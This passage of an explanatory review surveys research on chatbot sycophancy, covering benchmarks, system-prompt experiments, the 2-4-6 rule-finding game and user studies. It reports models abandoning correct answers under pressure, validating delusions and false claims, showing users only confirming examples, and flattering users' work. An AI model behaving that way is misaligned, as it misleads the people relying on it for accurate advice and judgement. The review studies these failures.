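### Three ways to put the user back

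In SycEval, the benchmark by Fanous and colleagues that supplied the sycophancy rates for the simulations, testers ask a model a question with a known answer and then dispute its reply. A model that abandons a correct answer was evidently able to produce it, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the error that follows.

Shaky knowledge may still contribute to both failures. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model was only slightly more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one, any contradicting claim could change its answer, whoever makes it. SycEval also depends on a visible reversal, but Ye and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues in which models under pressure soften a correct assessment gradually, so that no single reply clearly reverses it.

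ELEPHANT, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, tests chatbots on personal advice, where there is usually no correct answer to abandon. One set of prompts comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The testers use posts where other readers had judged the writer to be at fault. A second language model grades each reply on whether it affirms the user, avoids direct disagreement and accepts the assumptions built into the question. Another part of the benchmark presents the same conflict once from each side and counts how often the model clears both parties. This tests for sycophancy without deciding who was right, although in some quarrels nobody is much to blame and clearing both parties is fair.

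BASIL, by Atwell and colleagues, compares the model with a Bayesian agent. As Ye and colleagues describe it, BASIL defines sycophancy as how much further a model moves towards the user's view than a rational reasoner would after seeing the same evidence. In the supplement example, the ten trials together support a confidence of 24 per cent. Suppose people who are "fairly sure" a supplement works are right a little more often than others, enough to multiply the odds by 1.2. A rational adviser who heard that the user was fairly sure would move to about 28 per cent. If the chatbot moves to 50 per cent, the 22 points above the rational adviser's figure are sycophancy.

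The definition usefully allows for users who know something, but the tester has to supply the figure of 1.2. If the right figure were 2, the rational answer would be 39 per cent and the measured sycophancy would halve to 11 points. Ye and colleagues raise the same worry more generally when they ask what determines the rational baseline.

SycEval ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. SycEval's result is now old. *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models*, a United Nations University summary of SycEval, lists ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 among the models tested, and Google has replaced Gemini 1.5 several times since.

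None of these procedures measures which true facts a model mentions, so a chatbot could describe the three favourable trials to believers and the seven unfavourable ones to sceptics and still score fairly well on all of them. ELEPHANT's measure of framing probably comes closest. Conlon and Schwardmann did count the considerations on each side of a chatbot's advice, and found that the advice favoured the side the user already leaned towards.

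### One model, four sets of instructions

The clearest evidence that the two failures are separate comes from an experiment on a single model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In one version, they instructed the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. In another, they instructed it to be supportive and criticise gently, and in a third, to agree and validate even at the expense of accuracy. The default version had no such instructions.

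MMLU-Pro measured general knowledge with 12,032 exam-style questions, asked without any opinion from the user. The test of accuracy under pressure used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The model answered each question, and a simulated user then argued repeatedly for a different answer. The last two columns of the table come from ELEPHANT.

| Instructions | General knowledge, no user opinion | Accuracy after repeated challenge | Accepts the user's framing | Clears both sides of a quarrel |
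|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| None (default) | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, varied by only 1.3 points across the versions of the chatbot, while accuracy under pressure varied by 73 points. The MMLU-Pro scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

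The 8.7 per cent figure is the most dramatic but probably the least informative, because that version was instructed to agree with the user and mostly did, changing its answer to 86 per cent of the questions within the first two turns. The comparison between the default and objective versions matters more. The default model had no instruction to give in, yet it finished 22 points below the same model instructed to stand firm. MMLU-Pro is also not quite a test of hallucination, because it measures how many questions a model gets right, not whether it guesses instead of declining to answer. The model's knowledge stayed constant across the versions, but its willingness to guess may have changed.

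The objective version has an advantage in this test that it would not have in real conversations. The simulated user argues for answers that are wrong, or at least different from the model's own, so a model that never changed its answers would keep every correct one it started with. A high score could reflect good judgement or a tendency to keep the first answer whatever the user says.

Naveed and Fain also had the models comment on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user about the piece. When the user said "I really like" it, the default model's feedback became more positive in 94.7 per cent of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 90.4 per cent for the strongly sycophantic version. The default model had resisted factual pressure far better than the strongly sycophantic one, but it was at least as likely to give more positive feedback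 on work the user liked. Instructions to be objective lowered the figure to 65.2 per cent, but they had very little effect when the user disliked the piece. Even the objective version then gave harsher feedback about 93 per cent of the time.

These percentages need some care because GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded the feedback and ELEPHANT results. The original ELEPHANT compares models' replies with people's, whereas Naveed and Fain report only the models' rates. Their default model affirmed the user in 78.4 per cent of replies, and some of those affirmations will have been justified. Differences between versions are more reliable than any single rate. In the accompanying user study, people rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

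### How more recent models respond

Shapira and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In their main tests, they kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly, then added a claim in favour of the wrong option that another model had picked as most plausible. All four models sometimes abandoned a correct answer.

The more revealing test included questions the models had got wrong, for which the suggested answer was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the rate rose by only 6 points for Opus, to 27 per cent, and by 20 points for Sonnet, to 98 per cent. Opus was less sycophantic mainly because it was less likely to change its answer, whoever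 made the suggestion, and some of the answers it kept were wrong.

This is the closest these tests come to the opposite pattern, in which a model resists the user and keeps its own errors. Such a model would score well on a conventional sycophancy test that starts from correct answers.

Chatbots can be tested on questions of taste and prudence, which require little knowledge. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 600 everyday choices that people could reasonably defend either way and asked 17 models whether each was good or bad. They asked every question 30 times and kept only topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80 per cent of the time. They then asked again in a new conversation, where the user expressed a preference opposite to the model's verdict with a phrase such as "I am considering".

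The share of replies in which a model reversed its verdict ranged from 5.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7 per cent for Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. All eight closed commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, had rates of 17.5 per cent or lower. Newer models were not always steadier. The three Gemini models averaged 11 per cent, which implies a rate of at least 9 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash, well above that of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash.

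Jiang and colleagues argue that a reversal can only be sycophancy, because the user has supplied no new information, but that seems too strong. Whether it is good to work from home depends partly on whether the person asking likes being at home, and an adviser can consider that without flattering them. The pattern across topics fits this objection. Models reversed most often on education (39 per cent) and on relationships and the workplace (32 per cent each), and least often on the environment (7 per cent) and health (13 per cent). But the researchers had forbidden the models to mention the user's preference, so the reversed verdict read like neutral advice, and tailoring is harder to excuse when the user can't see it.

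They also found that more capable models reversed less. They measured capability with scores from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The models that people voted for most were therefore the least likely to reverse, which counts slightly against the view that pleasing people makes models sycophantic. But only 12 of the 17 models had scores, and the models that reversed most were small and fairly old, so we can infer little from this result about differences among leading models. Conlon and Schwardmann found that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic over time.

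Jiang and colleagues then tried to detect the reversals from the reply alone. Their best type of classifier, trained on thousands of labelled examples, ranked a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two general-purpose language models without this training scored only 59 and 54 per cent. These results are roughly what one would expect if sycophancy lies in the difference between two answers and only one is available to check. They are discouraging for anyone who hopes to attach warning labels automatically.

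### When the model had the right answer

Ignorance is unlikely to explain why a model agrees with an obvious falsehood. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a study in which users repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation, for example that a square has five sides. The seven models affirmed such statements in between 0.08 and 12.3 per cent of their responses.

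Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the statement from one exchange to the next. A model that had simply learned something false would probably repeat it more consistently. These rates are much lower than the losses in Naveed and Fain's test, perhaps because it is easier to argue for a popular misconception than for a five-sided square.

In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) found the same gap in long conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. The models, among them Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, affirmed claims in conversation that they criticised correctly when shown them in isolation. Luthra suspects, but has not tested, that a model's earlier approving replies make further approval more likely because they are part of the text from which it produces the next reply. The tests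 were small, and most of the interventions used only one model. Still, if Luthra is right, a user's first few friendly exchanges could affect all later answers, and a test made up of single questions would miss this effect.

### Inside the models

Research on the internal workings of models also suggests, with some complications, that sycophancy and hallucination are separate failures. According to Ye and colleagues, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreeing with users and praising them correspond to separable patterns inside a model, and that researchers can turn either pattern up or down without changing the other. If two forms of sycophancy are this distinct, it seems unlikely that a single mechanism produces both of them and hallucination as well.

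More direct evidence comes from the experiment in which Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights to make two small models less sycophantic. They also estimated how much removing each weight would disturb ordinary factual answers, and kept the weights that mattered most for those answers. The models also deferred less on unfamiliar questions and under kinds of pressure that the researchers had not used to choose the weights, while their scores for factual recall, reading and programming changed little.

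Researchers can therefore reduce a model's sycophancy while leaving its knowledge roughly unchanged. They designed this procedure to protect factual answers, so the result shows that sycophancy and knowledge can be separated, but not that they were separate to begin with. Some of the reliable corrections that the models then ignored would have replaced a wrong answer with a right one, so a less sycophantic model can repeat its mistakes for longer.

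To see how closely deference to users and acceptance of evidence are linked, Shapira and colleagues chose the weights again using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples reproduced 70 to 85 per cent of them, so the overlap is a bit under half of what would be expected if the two behaviours used the same weights. A similar selection based on recalling facts overlapped far less, so in these two models, at least, sycophancy has more in common with accepting evidence than with recalling facts.

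That supports their argument that sycophancy is partly faulty in-context updating, in which a model gives too much weight to something it has just read. One of their results is slight evidence against the argument, because models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. This extra weight given to the user looks more like sycophancy in the everyday sense.

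All of this requires access to a model's weights, as did earlier work by Wang and colleagues on how these answer changes arise inside a model. Jiang and colleagues note that such access isn't available for the closed models most people use.

### What remedies for hallucination do for sycophancy

Developers often reduce hallucination through retrieval, in which the model looks up documents and bases its answer on them, usually with citations. Retrieval may also help against false reassurance. When Shapira and colleagues had a user and an outside source each argue for a different wrong answer, models that changed their answers more often switched to the answer from whichever source the prompt presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin. The official result of a lookup tool was among the most persuasive sources they tried. Seven unfavourable trials that a chatbot has just retrieved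 are therefore likely to influence its answer more than a user's remark that the supplement works.

The same result shows how retrieval can fail, because every answer that the sources recommended in that test was wrong and the models followed them anyway. Most models moved nearly as far toward the wrong answer when there was no real lookup and the user only said that a tool had returned it. A user who writes "I looked this up and it said the supplement works" may get much the same agreement as one whose chatbot actually searched.

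Retrieval does not control which of the retrieved documents the chatbot describes. A chatbot that cites only the three favourable trials is behaving like the factual sycophant in the simulations.

Training a model to abstain when it is unsure lowers its hallucination rate almost by definition. Abstention should also prevent some false reassurance, in cases where the model doesn't know the answer and would otherwise give the one the user seemed to expect. But the tests above mostly begin with questions the model has answered correctly, so it has no ignorance to admit. The model also has no reason to abstain from describing three real trials.

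Abstention can even become a new way for a chatbot to give in to a user. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that a supplement does not work, the user objects, and the chatbot replies that the question is difficult and experts disagree. A hallucination test would count that reply as a harmless refusal to guess, even though the user has talked the chatbot out of a correct answer.

### What remedies for sycophancy do for accuracy

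The simplest remedy is to give the model an instruction. Naveed and Fain's objective prompt raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points and lowered general knowledge by 1.3 points, but their tests could not show whether the model would still listen to a user who was right. Shapira and colleagues examined this with prompts that warned the models only about deferring to the user. This reduced deference to users, but it also made the models follow reliable sources less. Across the leading models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean they moved in exact proportion. In two smaller models, where the researchers also tried adjusting internal activity directly, the correlation was 0.90.

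A developer could get a low sycophancy score by making a model obstinate, and the score alone would not show this. Shapira and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a remedy for sycophancy also measure how often the model accepts a justified correction. That seems right, and it would take little extra work, since the same questions can be used for both measurements.

Instructions may also lose their effect over time. When Luthra told a model to "be honest" at the fourth turn of a conversation, it pushed back against the simulated user's claims, but it went back to affirming them within a few turns as the user carried on as before. An instruction at the start of every conversation might work for longer than one given partway through.

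*Ask Don't Tell*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the answer is. Users can therefore reduce sycophancy somewhat themselves. Asking "Does this supplement work?" is safer than saying that it does. But the people who would benefit most from this advice are already convinced, so they tend to make statements instead of asking questions.

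Training can reduce sycophancy more permanently, and Ye and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues that did so with artificially generated examples. But reducing one form of sycophancy does not necessarily reduce another. OpenAI reported changes meant to make GPT-5 less sycophantic when it launched the model in August 2025. According to Ye and colleagues, the model was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, in the kind of personal advice that tests of factual pressure leave out.

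Training a model to be warm can worsen both failures. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models trained to sound warmer and more empathetic became less reliable as well as more sycophantic. Such training can evidently reduce accuracy in ways unrelated to agreeing with the user. But friendliness may not have to do this much damage. Naveed and Fain's supportive version scored as well as the others on general knowledge, and its accuracy fell only when someone argued with it.

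## Experiments on finding a hidden rule and solving problems

Tests of chatbots measure the answers, not how they affect readers. To measure that effect, researchers need a problem with a definite solution that participants don't already know, so that they can compare participants' confidence with how often they are right. Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that psychologists have used since 1960.

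### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them after each set whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

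Six students were right the first time they announced a rule, and 22 were wrong. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos. A student with that idea might try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and get a yes both times. Every triple that goes up in twos will get a yes, because it is also in increasing order. To discover the mistake, the student has to try a triple that breaks the supposed rule, such as 2-4-7, and find that it gets a yes too.

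Students whose first answer was wrong had tried an average of 3.7 triples before announcing it, compared with 8 for those who were right, and far fewer of their triples went against the ideas they had written down. After Wason rejected a rule, the next triple still fitted that rule in just over half of cases. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which uses the same task to test language models, reports that 21 of the 29 students eventually found the correct rule.

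Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit positive testing, which means checking cases where you expect the answer to be yes. They argue that it is often the better way to find a mistake. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have an illness, and a doctor uses a theory to identify 100 people as ill, 60 of them correctly. If the doctor examines one of those 100 people, the chance of finding an error is 40 per cent, compared with about 0.4 per cent for one of the other 9,900, of whom 40 are ill.

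When a theory picks out as many cases as actually have the property, the ratio of these two chances is (1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the share of all cases that have the property. Here p is 1 per cent, so the ratio is 99. Positive testing is the better strategy for any property that fewer than half the cases have, provided that the theory picks out about the right number of cases. In the 2-4-6 task, the usual theory picks out far too few cases, and all of them fit the true rule, so a positive test can never show that the theory is wrong. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who thinks advertising has to be on television, when any visual advertising would work. Every television commercial succeeds, so the manufacturer never learns that magazine advertisements would work too.

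The manufacturer could still try a magazine. Someone who asks a chatbot for examples leaves that choice to the chatbot.

### When the chatbot chooses the triples

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online to play a version of the game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. This time the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and the chatbot supplied the triples. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. The chatbot then showed a second triple and a third, and participants guessed and rated again after each. The game took about five minutes. A different language model judged the final guesses and accepted only those that required even numbers and nothing else.

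Each participant played with one of five versions of the chatbot, which differed only in their instructions. The last column shows how much average confidence changed from the first round to the third.

| Version | How it chose triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of random even numbers, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To break the person's guess but fit the true rule, such as 2-8-14 for "goes up by two" | 14.1% | −20.6 |
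| Agreeable | No instruction about triples, but told to validate the person's thinking enthusiastically | 11.8% | No higher than +9.5 |
| Confirming | To fit both the person's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No instruction about triples or praise | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot ended slightly more confident than they began, though about 94 per cent of them were wrong. Most people in the random group were also wrong, but their confidence had fallen sharply, so they knew they had not found the answer.

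Participants who could choose their own triples might have done better, even with positive tests. Klayman and Ha use "three even numbers" as an example of a rule that only partly overlaps with the guess "goes up by two". A person testing that guess could easily try 7-9-11, hear that it doesn't fit the rule and learn that the guess is wrong. But a chatbot that shows only examples that fit the rule will never show 7-9-11, so the person sees only true examples and none that would reveal the mistake.

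### Why one example is so persuasive

A small version of the game shows how much a single triple can mislead a careful reasoner. Suppose the numbers run only from 2 to 20 and a player is considering two rules. The narrow rule is "even numbers going up by two", and the broad rule is "any three even numbers". The range has ten even numbers, so the broad rule allows 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordered triples if numbers can repeat. The narrow rule allows only eight, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20.

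The chatbot now shows 8-10-12. If it picks at random from the triples that fit the rule, the chance of this triple is 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. The triple therefore favours the narrow rule by 125 to 1, even though it is also a true example of the broad rule. A player who thought the two rules equally likely should now be 99.2 per cent sure of the narrow one, and a second triple of the same kind would raise the odds to 15,625 to 1.

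If the chatbot instead picks triples to match the player's guess, it will show one of the same eight whichever rule is true. The chance of seeing 8-10-12 is then 1 in 8 under both rules, so seeing it doesn't help the player tell which rule is correct. As with the three favourable supplement trials, the player's only mistake is to assume the sample is fair.

A random triple would almost always have shown the player immediately that the narrow rule was wrong, because 992 of the 1,000 triples that fit the broad rule break the narrow one. Many of them also break other tempting guesses. For example, 14-4-10 rules out equal steps, increasing order and going up by two, whereas the disconfirming chatbot's 2-8-14 leaves the first two open. This may be why random triples helped people more than triples chosen to contradict them, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

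The confirming chatbot's two triples raised the real participants' confidence by 9.5 points on average, less than the ideal reasoner's would have risen. Some people probably had little room to rise. Average confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at about 57 or higher, and every group had seen the same first triple. But a reasoner who began at 57 in the small game would pass 99 after one more confirming triple. Either the participants were already very confident or they gave the new examples much less weight than the ideal reasoner would. They may also have been considering many more than two rules.

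### How strong the results are

About 28 people in the random group discovered the rule, compared with 6 in the default group, out of roughly 100 in each. This roughly fivefold difference is the experiment's most striking result. Batista and Griffiths did not include the comparison in the plan they registered before collecting data, so it is exploratory. However, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, as its 95 per cent confidence interval is 13 to 34 percentage points.

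Drop-out is a more serious worry, because 16.1 per cent of the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of the confirming group. Perhaps people who found the random numbers baffling were more likely to give up. Drop-out may exaggerate the results, but it can't explain them. If a similar share left without a final guess and all of them would have failed, the random group's discovery rate would still have been about 25 per cent. If the confidence of those who dropped out had not changed at all, the group's average fall would still have been about 48 points.

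The planned comparisons of how many people found the rule gave weaker evidence. As the researchers predicted, fewer people found it with confirming triples than with disconfirming ones (8.4 per cent compared with 14.1), but the difference was not statistically significant. People using the default chatbot found the rule significantly less often than those using the disconfirming one, but only on a one-sided test, which counts evidence in the predicted direction alone. The two-sided confidence interval just includes zero difference.

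Comparisons between groups give much firmer evidence about confidence. The confirming and disconfirming groups ended 30 points apart. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose 10.5 points in the confirming group and fell 15.8 points in the disconfirming group. But most of the gap comes from people losing confidence when they saw disconfirming examples, not from people gaining it when they saw confirming ones. The rise of 5.4 points with the default chatbot is statistically significant but small, so it is more accurate to say that this chatbot failed to create doubt than that it created certainty.

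Each rating also applies only to the rule a person was proposing at the time. Someone might have guessed "goes up by two" in the first round and "even numbers going up by two" in the third, so their two ratings would be for different beliefs.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved indistinguishably from the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. They infer this from the participants' results, using a loose standard for equivalence. For the rate of discovering the rule, the standard allowed a difference of 11.9 percentage points in either direction, so triple the default rate would have been within the margin. For confidence, it allowed 11.3 points, and a chatbot with no effect on confidence would have been within that distance of the confirming one.

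It is also unclear whether the default chatbot was being sycophantic, because no version of it chose triples without seeing the participant's guess. A chatbot that had not seen the guess might well have followed 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 as a natural next example, and confirmed many people's guesses by accident. Language models also use positive tests, which fit their current guess, when they look for a rule themselves. In the 1,200 rule-finding games analysed in *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models were much less likely to succeed when more of their tests were positive. A model that searches this way may choose examples for other people in the same way, without any tendency to please them.

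Batista and Griffiths suggest several other causes, including that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it. The participant sees the same misleading examples whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Training a model to disagree with users more often would not necessarily teach it to choose informative examples.

### Praise and selection

The results for the agreeable chatbot are some evidence that the harm comes more from selection than from praise. The researchers instructed this chatbot to make people feel intelligent and correct, adapting the instructions from an earlier study by Rathje and colleagues. Twice as many people found the rule with it as with the default chatbot, and confidence rose no more than it did with the confirming chatbot. If praise were the main problem, the agreeable chatbot should have produced the fewest discoveries and the largest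 rise in confidence.

The difference in discovery is only about 12 people compared with 6, which could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that praise helped. There is also no sign that praise made things worse than the default chatbot's ordinary choice of examples did. The confirming version was not instructed to flatter anyone, but it still left people confident and mostly wrong.

However, the agreeable chatbot chose its own triples, and the instruction to be enthusiastic may have affected its choices. To separate the effect of the praise from the effect of the triples, researchers would need to show people the same triples with and without praise. Praise for a guess at a number puzzle may also matter less to people than praise for their marriage or business plan.

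The puzzle differs from ordinary chatbot use in other ways. Participants had nothing at stake and no earlier opinion to defend, and they could not ask about triples of their own. A real user who wonders whether odd numbers would work can ask, though many people might not think to. Batista and Griffiths describe research by Leung and Urminsky on internet searches, in which people often typed phrases such as "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would have given them a fuller picture. They did not recognise that their searches were one-sided.

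### Beginners with a faulty program

People who solve problems with a chatbot usually bring their own theories about what is wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two prediction programs, one that identified people with high incomes and one that judged the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, and the researchers balanced the order and which chatbot went with which program.

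Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and worked in two steps. First, a language model was given the solutions and listed any misconceptions in the student's message. For example, a student might ask how to fix underfitting, where a program has learned too little from its data, when the real problem was that it had memorised the data too closely. A second model then used this list to write the reply. The highly sycophantic version was instructed to support the student's ideas. The other had no such instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions simply because it had the list.

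On 80 questions that contained misconceptions, an automated grader judged the sycophantic chatbot's reply more validating in 90 per cent of cases and the other chatbot's reply more accurate in 68 per cent. The two did not differ significantly on open questions without misconceptions, and their scores on general computer science tests were nearly identical. The sycophantic chatbot therefore gave worse advice when a student was mistaken, despite having similar knowledge of the subject. Much of that advice was false reassurance, so this experiment, unlike the number game, doesn't isolate the effect of selecting true information.

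Bo and colleagues measured how much students improved their programs on a scale where 0 per cent meant that the program performed no better than before and 100 per cent meant that it performed as well as one with all four errors fixed. The average improvement was 49.3 per cent with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8 per cent with the sycophantic one. The latter figure was not significantly above zero. Individual results varied very widely in both conditions.

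Students asked both chatbots similar numbers of questions based on misconceptions, and they followed the advice about equally often. But with the sycophantic chatbot, they spent 47.4 per cent of their working time relying on unhelpful advice, compared with 3 per cent with the other. One student asked such a question, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the misconception, and spent several more exchanges trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

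Correction did not always work either. Another student thought that a program could not be memorising its data because it used only six features. The less sycophantic chatbot said directly that this was wrong, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

### What happened to the misconceptions

Before and after using each chatbot, the students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers reversed the scores for false statements, so a positive number always meant confidence in the right answer. This measures calibration more directly than the number game does, because the students rated the same statements both times.

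The less sycophantic chatbot significantly improved the average score, mostly by weakening or reversing wrong beliefs. The sycophantic one produced no significant change. Neither chatbot significantly affected students' confidence in beliefs that were already correct. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two, so the less sycophantic chatbot helped students mainly by changing how confident they were.

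Bo and colleagues say that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but this claim is stronger than their ratings support. With the sycophantic chatbot, students kept their mistaken beliefs but did not become significantly surer of them, while the other chatbot helped them give those beliefs up. As in the number game, most of the measured difference arose because the sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to doubt their beliefs.

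Students who often used chatbots were significantly less affected. In the statistical model, the estimated effect of sycophancy on the ratings was about 22 points, and the offsetting effect of frequent use was about 17. If infrequent users are the model's baseline, as is usual, the harm to frequent users was only about 4 points. This result is encouraging but fragile, since only nine students used chatbots less than daily.

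The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary chatbots. As the researchers acknowledge, the less sycophantic version had unusual help from another model, which had looked at the solutions and pointed out the student's mistakes. This made it more like a tutor with an answer key than an ordinary chatbot, which the study did not test for comparison. The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own theories. In early trials, people who just asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both versions. Asking an open question may therefore protect a beginner quite well, at least when the chatbot can find the fault.

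### Survival rankings and emails

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little experience of chatbots to imagine themselves in emergencies and rank items by how useful they would be for survival. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed their ranking with an unmodified GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. The researchers compared each ranking with one by experts.

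People who started with better rankings received better advice. For each item in a person's first list that was not on the experts' list, the chatbot recommended about 0.25 more wrong items on average. Final rankings also tended to be slightly worse when the chatbot repeated more of a person's errors. Repeating all of the errors rather than none was associated with a final score about 0.09 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

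This fits the idea that chatbots give users' mistakes back to them as advice, but the study did not vary how sycophantic the chatbot was. People who made poor rankings may have described the problem badly or asked less useful questions, so any adviser might have helped them less. Koyuturk and colleagues also point out that a language model may repeat items because they appear in the conversation, even if it has no tendency to agree with the user.

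Halfway through, all participants watched a video that warned them about sycophancy. About half then learned specific techniques, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a question and asking for criticism. The others learned general tips for writing clear prompts. Compared with the general tips, the specific training did not reduce how many of a person's errors the chatbot repeated, but it made the chatbot much less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the person had. Final rankings did not improve significantly more in either group, so any change in the chatbot's advice had no clear benefit for people's decisions.

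In another experiment, sycophancy made no detectable difference to the quality of people's work. Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a draft, got feedback at least twice from one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, then revised the draft. The chatbot could comment on the draft but not rewrite it. A language model scored the emails from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had given the feedback.

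The average improvement ranged from 0.24 points with the strongly sycophantic version to 0.34 with the objective one. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first drafts, the final scores did not differ significantly. People who received objective feedback added about 15 words to their emails, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, but the extra words did not noticeably improve the result.

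The confidence intervals rule out large differences from the default chatbot in this task. The null result doesn't contradict the study of beginners, because this task left less room for sycophancy to do harm. Most adults can already write an adequate complaint about headphones, and feedback of any kind raised the scores by only about 0.3 points. The programming students had specific false theories, which the sycophantic chatbot supported, and pursuing those theories used up the time they needed to find the real errors.

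## Experiments on opinions and personal conflicts

An opinion on gun control or one side of a family quarrel can't be marked right or wrong, the way Batista and Griffiths could mark every guess in their number game. Researchers who study these subjects instead compare people who have talked to different chatbots, and the comparison they choose limits what they can conclude.

An experiment that compares an agreeable chatbot with a challenging one needs a third group, which uses no chatbot or talks to one about something else, to show which chatbot changed people's views. For example, people might rate from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right in a quarrel, averaging 6 after discussing it with the agreeable chatbot and 4 after discussing it with the challenging one. If the third group averages 6, the challenging chatbot accounts for the whole difference, and if it averages 4, the agreeable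 one does. Comparison with a neutral chatbot is also useful, but it shows what agreement adds to ordinary advice, not the total effect of the advice.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the default chatbot, a second with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and a third with a chatbot instructed to question those views and suggest other perspectives. The fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal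 healthcare.

Participants rated their opinion and their certainty both before and after the conversation. The researchers used the opinion ratings to calculate attitude extremity, which is how far an opinion lies from the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a move from 70 to 80 or from 30 to 20 makes an opinion ten points more extreme.

The agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the reverse. The design included a group that talked only about pets, so these results don't depend on comparing the two kinds of chatbot with each other. The results may not be very robust, though, because Conlon and Schwardmann write that the explicitly agreeable and disagreeable models in the same experiments "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

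They also report that the default chatbots had no effect, which matters more for everyday use than the other results because few people instruct a chatbot to validate their politics. This result doesn't show that the default chatbots were impartial. They may have leaned towards the user too weakly to change anyone's mind in a few minutes, or they may be more careful about politics than about other subjects. Naveed and Fain cite earlier tests by Perez and colleagues in which models were less sycophantic about political statements.

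Naveed and Fain's own study of opinions found even less evidence that a chatbot's agreement changes people's views. They asked 200 people to discuss three proposals with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini described earlier. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Discussions averaged about three and a half exchanges. The table gives the share of discussions in which each change occurred.

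| Version | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
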